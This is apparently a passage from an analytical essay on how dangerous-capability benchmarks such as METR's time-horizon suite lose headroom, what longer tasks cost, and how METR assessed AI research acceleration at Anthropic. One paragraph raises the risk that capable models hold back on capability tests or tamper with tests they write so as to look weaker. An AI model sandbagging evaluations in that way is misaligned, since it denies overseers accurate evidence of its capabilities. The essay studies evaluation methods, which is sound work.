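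A bias that affected everyone METR timed would cause larger errors. If they were all faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. A true threshold of 40 hours could then appear anywhere from 17 to 92 hours on the test's scale.

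The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If the human times are all too short by the same factor, so are the horizons, and the growth from one model to the next is unaffected. The measure is therefore better suited to estimating how long a given number of doublings will take than to deciding whether a model has reached 40 hours.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this. Suppose typical professionals would need twice the recorded time on the longest tasks but the recorded time on the short ones. A horizon that seemed to rise from 1 hour to 8 would really have risen from 1 to 16. If that took a year, the true doubling time would be three months instead of four, and headroom would run out sooner than the developer expected.

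### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and most of the evidence comes from METR's own paper. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few have penalties for mistakes. METR replied that it agrees about these limits and that horizons apply to well-specified work done by someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

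This objection matters less when a test is used to rule out a dangerous capability than when it is used to rule one in. If tidy tasks overstate what AI models can do, a model that fails them would probably fail the messy versions too, so a low time horizon is still reassuring. A high time horizon is weaker evidence that a model has the capability, because models can do much worse at real work than on tests.

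According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of AI hype, welcomed the judgement tasks in METR's November suite and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work.

Outside software, human working time may not measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR work in which human time was only weakly related to AI success on tasks about understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work. METR expects time horizons across all valuable kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A developer with a threshold in biology or persuasion would have to check that longer tasks are harder for AI models before using a time horizon to measure headroom.

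### Would an 80% horizon leave more range?

When METR published its result for Mythos Preview, some commentators worried that the model had broken the chart. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at the arbitrary level of 50% success, and that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% and even more at 95%. The numbers seem to support this. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which is 2.9 doublings below the 30-hour maximum, whereas its 50% horizon of 16 hours is only 0.9 doublings below.

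Marcus is right that the model still failed many tasks. To see how much those failures matter, suppose that the 31 long tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 8 and 30 hours, and that a model's 50% horizon is always four times its 80% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Expected failures on the 31 long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 15 |
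| 32 hours | 8 hours | 10 |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 6 |
| 128 hours | 32 hours | 4 |
| 256 hours | 64 hours | 2 |

The suite can still measure progress for a while after the 50% horizon passes 16 hours, but each doubling changes the result on fewer tasks. A model at 128 hours and one at 256 differ by about two failures, and two faulty tasks would hide that difference. Reporting the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one doesn't change any row of this table, because both describe the same successes and failures.

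METR also computes both horizons from one curve with two parameters. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the horizons are therefore not independent, and that a model can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at very hard tasks. Suppose a successor to Opus 4.6 does no better on short tasks but much better on long ones, so that its 50% horizon doubles to 24 hours while β falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Its 80% horizon would then drop from 1.2 hours to 1.1. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, and METR found that other reasonable curves could double them.

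Stricter success rates make these problems worse. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, a model has to solve 84% of the sound ones to score 80% and all of them to score 95%. Most of the extra range that Marcus sees at 95% could then come from faulty tasks. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon, which would need many more very short tasks.

A developer could adopt Marcus's stricter standard by changing its threshold from 50% success on 8-hour tasks to 80%. Mythos Preview is past the first threshold but one doubling short of the second. A model that meets the second has a 50% horizon of 32 hours, which is beyond the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. The stricter standard therefore puts more distance between the model and the threshold, but it also moves the threshold from one doubling below the measurement limit to one doubling above it, which leaves the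 test with no headroom.

The right success rate depends on the threat. A model that replaces research staff has to be reliable, so even 80% may be too low. An attacker can often try again and may need only one success. Retrying helps, but less than it would if attempts were independent. Assuming GPT-5's pattern of results near its horizon, and a 50% chance of success on each task it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, one attempt succeeds 50% of the time and ten attempts succeed at least once on about 67% of tasks. For threats where an attacker can retry, a developer should set the threshold at a success rate of 50% or lower, where version 1.1 already lacks long enough tasks.

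## How long headroom lasts and what it costs to renew

METR released version 1.1 of its suite on 29 January 2026. Soon afterwards, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the suite as "nearly saturated" and in need of longer tasks. Tests lose headroom as models improve, so designers need to know how long a test will last and whether they can build the next one in time.

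### Months of use

The table lists tests for which both dates are known at least roughly.

| Test | Released or first reported | First model at or near the top | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, error-finding task | July 2024 | September 2024 (75%, against 79% for experts) | 2 |
| METR's first suite | March 2025 | METR replaced it in January 2026 | 10 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | mid-2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 (98%) | a little over 12 |
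| METR's suite 1.1 | January 2026 | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, over 80% of tasks) | 1 |
| AISI's Cooling Tower | April 2026 | May 2026 (3 of 10 runs) | 1 |
| MirrorCode | April 2026 | partly saturated during development | 0 |
| AISI's Zero Energy | late 2026 | every run by both Astra models at first use | 0 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. Three completed runs out of ten is far from a full score, and METR replaced its first suite before any model had reached a full score on it. The selection also makes lifetimes look too short, because tests that are still unsolved, such as FrontierCyber's Elite challenges and most of the tasks in *PaperBenchX*, have no end date. Even so, four of the seven tests lasted a month or less, and all four date from 2026.

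Replacements take longer than that to build. Zero Energy took five months. METR took ten months to get from its first suite to version 1.1, and almost ten more before it added tasks on 20 November 2026. METR had warned on 8 May that version 1.1 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so for more than six months it had no published suite that could measure the best models.

A designer can allow for this delay by aiming further ahead. If the best models have a time horizon of *h* today, and the new test takes *B* months to build and should last *L* months after release, its tasks have to reach

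top = *h* × 2^((*B* + *L*) / doubling time)

Starting from the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the formula gives these lengths:

| Months to build | Months of use | Top if horizons double every 3.6 months | Top if they double every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 133 hours | 57 hours |
| 5 | 12 | 422 hours | 114 hours |
| 10 | 6 | 348 hours | 102 hours |
| 10 | 12 | 1,100 hours | 203 hours |

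At the faster pace, a test that takes ten months to build and should then last a year needs tasks that would take a person more than six months of full-time work. Halving the construction time reduces the required task length to about ten weeks.

A developer with a single fixed threshold can stop building harder tests once models have actually crossed it, because no test can then correctly rule out that they have. Renewal matters when the hardest tasks in the old test fall below the threshold, when the developer has a second, higher threshold, or when the test's answers have leaked into training data.

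### The price of longer tasks

One METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, thought a modest extension could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. The extension would have 50 new 32-hour tasks with two human baselines each, which takes 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work. A million dollars works out to about $312 an hour, roughly twice the $150 that METR assumed for the speedrun. At $150 an hour, the baselines would cost $480,000. For comparison, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had cost about $100,000.

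With the number of tasks fixed, the cost doubles whenever their length does:

| Task length | Hours for 100 baselines | Cost at $312 an hour | Working days for one baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $1 million | 4 |
| 64 hours | 6,400 | $2 million | 8 |
| 128 hours | 12,800 | $4 million | 16 |
| 256 hours | 25,600 | $8 million | 32 |
| 512 hours | 51,200 | $16 million | 64 |

If designers keep pace with the best models, the cost of a test suite grows as fast as time horizons do. *METR Time Horizons* converts METR's old doubling time of seven months into growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and its title gives the newer rate as tenfold a year. At the newer rate, a suite that costs $1 million this year would cost $10 million next year.

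These figures hold only if everyone finishes. METR discards failed attempts, so if half of them fail, getting two usable times takes four attempts and doubles the cost. Estimating a strong model's horizon to within half a doubling each way would take nearly 400 long tasks, which would cost about $8 million at 32 hours each. Ruling out a capability costs less because it requires only an upper bound. The same 3,200 hours would cover two baselines on each of ten 160-hour tasks, and if the model failed all ten, that would rule out a success rate above 26% on such tasks.

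Spending more money cannot make a single baseline faster. A 900-hour task takes one person more than five months. In that time, a 900-hour time horizon would grow to about 2,450 hours at the faster pace.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, argues that METR has the money and should simply add more tasks of 16 hours to five days. One commenter replied that collecting even an incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years. The commenter expected the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially, and the results to become less meaningful because most jobs of more than 16 hours are not self-contained. Another commenter pointed out that fewer and fewer programmers can complete such tasks. A METR employee agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a "real problem" and said that METR was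 working on it, but that money was not the only obstacle.

The critique is right that a few dozen more long tasks would have helped in the spring. But by the time METR had built them, testing the best models might have required tasks several times as long.

### Cheaper ways to build hard tasks

The largest saving would come from estimating human times instead of measuring them. One reply to the critique suggests calibrating AI models as judges of task length. Individual estimates can be poor, with a typical error of about 1.5 doublings even for METR's own experts. But a designer could time people on a sample of the tasks and use the results to correct the other estimates. Timing ten of the fifty 32-hour tasks twice would take 640 hours and cost about $200,000. If the errors are independent, the designer could then estimate any shared bias to within about half a doubling. The sample has to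 include the longest tasks, because a judge that is accurate on 8-hour tasks may be badly wrong on 200-hour ones.

Designers can also generate tasks from existing work. In MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, agents rewrite existing software, and the original shows what the new version should do. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. But METR found the tasks less representative than those in its existing suite, and models seemed to have partly saturated them before the test was finished.

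AI models could build tests themselves, which works best when a task is easier to set than to solve. For example, a model can plant a weakness in a network and record its location even if it couldn't find a similar one unaided. But AISI left planted weaknesses out of Zero Energy, so this method produces the kind of task AISI was trying to avoid. METR also found in November that current models are poor at designing useful tests.

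A developer would also have to trust the model that builds the test. METR has begun to study whether AI systems can tamper with evaluations, and it notes that capable models may hold back on capability tests. A model that both writes and takes a test has two opportunities to make itself look weak. People can check a sample of its tasks, but the most difficult tasks will be the hardest to check.

### A model of detection rates

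A limited budget raises the question of where on the difficulty scale to spend it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this choice. They place every capability on one line, from harmless to extremely dangerous, and write *y*ₜ for the true level of the best AI system at time *t*. Tests detect some levels more reliably than others, which a sensitivity function *r*(*y*) describes. Evaluators report the highest level that any test detects, ŷ. The probability that this reading is no higher than some level *y* is

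*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ

The more sensitive testing there is between *y* and the system's true level, the less likely evaluators are to miss everything in that range.

Suppose the sensitivity is a constant *k* up to the top of the test and zero above it. For a system that has passed the top, the chance of detecting that it has crossed a threshold is

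*P*(detection) = 1 − exp(−*k* × headroom)

With *k* = 1 per level, one level of headroom gives a 63% chance of detection, two levels give 86%, and three give 95%. With no headroom, the chance is zero, however capable the system becomes. Below the top of the test, lower sensitivity delays detection. On average, models get 1/*k* levels past the threshold before a test detects the crossing. If a level is one doubling of task length and *k* is 1, the average delay is 3.6 months at the recent pace.

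Bova and colleagues advise building tests both near the current estimated frontier and at more severe levels. In a small example that illustrates why, the best system starts at level 0, the threshold is at level 2, and the evaluator has four units of sensitivity to allocate across levels 0 to 4.

| How the budget is spent | Average reading for a system at level 2 | Chance of detecting the crossing when a system is at level 3 |
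|---|---|---|
| All on levels 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 0% |
| All on levels 2 to 4 | 0 | 86% |
| Evenly on levels 0 to 4 | 1.1 | 63% |

Splitting tests evenly between near-frontier and severe capabilities works tolerably well both for following progress up to the threshold and for detecting the crossing. An evaluator who tests only near the frontier can follow that progress but misses the crossing, while testing only severe capabilities gives a good chance of detecting the crossing but no warning that it is coming.

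The formula assumes that tests can be ordered by severity. Bova and colleagues support this by noting that AI safety researchers generally expect more severe capabilities to be harder to achieve. The ordering can fail when a test covers several skills, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains in hacking and evasion showed. A more severe capability may also be easier to achieve, since a short biology task could be more dangerous than a month of programming.

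The model also assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level. The highest level detected is then a lower limit on danger, so the formula is useful for rule-ins but not for rule-outs. A leaked solution or a faulty check would break this assumption and make the reading too high. Bova and colleagues expect larger failures from uncertainty about how AI capabilities will develop and from competition between AI companies. Either can prevent evaluators from building good tests in time or stop a company from acting on the results.

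### Linking old tests to new ones

When models score near the maximum on a test, a developer can keep measurements comparable by linking the test to a harder one through models that have taken both. Suppose all the tasks on an old test have difficulty 0 and model A solves 90% of them, so its ability is 2.2 logits. If A solves 20% of the tasks on a new test, those tasks are 1.4 logits above its ability, at 3.6. Model B has taken only the new test and solves 70% of it, which puts its ability at 4.4. B would have scored about 99% on the old test, which would make it hard to distinguish from much stronger models.

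A threshold that experts placed on the old test keeps its position on the joint scale, so nobody has to set it again for the new test. But each link between tests adds error. If both tests have 50 tasks and only model A has taken both, the link has a standard error of about 0.6 logits. Four such links in a row have a combined standard error of about 1.2 logits, or 1.4 doublings of task length by Liu and colleagues' conversion. The error is smaller when more models have taken both tests.

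The Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks in this way and gives each AI model a single score. Anthropic's version, called its capability index in earlier sections, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the research group's work. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. The two sets overlap little, so scores on Anthropic's index cannot be compared directly with scores on the public index.

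Linking benchmarks cannot supply difficult tasks that none of them contain, and adding more easy benchmarks will not put a firm upper limit on the best model's ability. Epoch AI's public index has the same kind of lopsided interval as Anthropic's. It gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval that extends 4.4 points up but only 2.5 down. A new test on which every model scores zero cannot be linked either.

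Equal gains on such an index also need not correspond to equal gains in anything outside it. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, whereas METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration that October. Epoch AI says the main limit on this kind of analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span a wide enough range of models.

### METR inside Anthropic

In November 2026, a linked scale became the main public evidence on whether Anthropic had reached its AI research threshold of two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold (Rodriguez, *AI is now building AI twice as fast*). It also said that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026) and that it was less confident in its conclusion than before.

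Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives two estimates. On Anthropic's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, based partly on evidence it could not publish, was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Both ranges include the threshold of 2, so neither establishes whether Anthropic was above or below it.

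Harder tests would have narrowed the first estimate. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models had gained about 13.6 index points a year. The upper end of the interval for Mythos 5.1 was 7 points above its score, or about half a year of progress at that rate. In an estimate based on two models a year apart, a 7-point error in the second model's score would change the estimated speed-up by 0.5, enough to raise it from 1.9 to 2.4. METR fitted its trend to more than two models, which reduces the effect, but the newest models have the least reliable scores and the most influence on the recent slope.

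The published interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how task difficulties are distributed gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of those newer models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

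The philosopher Toby Ord read the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and he put the speed-up at only about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and Rodriguez adds that the redacted part made METR take the doubling more seriously. Ord's argument is a good reason not to rely on the index alone, but outsiders cannot judge the reply without the redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

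Progress on mathematics benchmarks had not sped up much, even though AI models were starting to solve famous open problems. Saturation is a likely reason. An index that includes many saturated tests could therefore understate an acceleration. It could also overstate one because it relies on easily graded tasks. OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found that progress had sped up only slightly, according to Mother Jones.

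METR also examined Anthropic's August conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Figures in the private version of the risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97, which Brinsa says METR would rather have called roughly two than less than two. The estimate was only 0.03 below the threshold of 2, and its uncertainty was far larger than that gap, so a cautious developer would have treated the threshold as crossed.

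If the faster pace also applies to task length, two doublings of headroom would last 3.6 months instead of 7.2. AISI took longer than 3.6 months to build Zero Energy.

### Will any benchmark still work in mid-2027?

The METR researcher who estimated the cost of new tasks also predicted that if progress continued at its early-2026 pace, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models. Benchmarks were saturating faster while their replacements took more money and time to build, so a new one might saturate before it was finished. The researcher added that better measurement would eventually stop being reassuring anyway, because at some point the models really would be dangerous.

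MirrorCode and Zero Energy both fit the prediction about new tests saturating. The claim about all existing benchmarks is harder to assess because it depends on the threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, task length would double about twice between December 2026 and July 2027. A test on which models are still three or four doublings below the threshold could last until then, especially in fields where models improve more slowly than in programming. For AI research and hacking, where the best models have reached or neared their developers' thresholds, the prediction looks sound.

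Some readers replied that evaluators could use unsolved problems. They could give a new batch of research questions to several generations of models on the same day, which would show how much the models had improved without any risk that later ones had learned the answers from earlier solutions. Someone else suggested simulated companies or games in which a model can always do better. A third suggestion was to give models real work that needs doing anyway, as a pilot study. All three would extend the measurable range, but a developer would still have to decide which result corresponds to its threshold.

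The researcher considered three substitutes for benchmarks, and none of them is clearly faster or more reliable.

METR's early-2025 uplift trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and newer data suggest it now speeds them up. But METR considers the method unreliable today. Some programmers refused to take part, or left out tasks, because they expected AI to help so much, which makes the measured benefit too small. Others run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done. Uplift trials also take months, which is as long as some tests keep their headroom.

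Expert surveys are quick, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and real gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, when the company was progressing about twice as fast, though productivity and company progress are different measures. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

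Outside assessors can combine all of this with confidential data, as METR did at Anthropic, but they still depend on the developer's cooperation. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores, which had the same limits at the top of the scale. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

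Mother Jones reports that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR now requires staff in that position to recuse themselves. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission for internal access. Outsiders can dispute the published tasks or scores of a saturated benchmark, but readers of METR's assessment have to trust its judgement on the evidence that mattered most.
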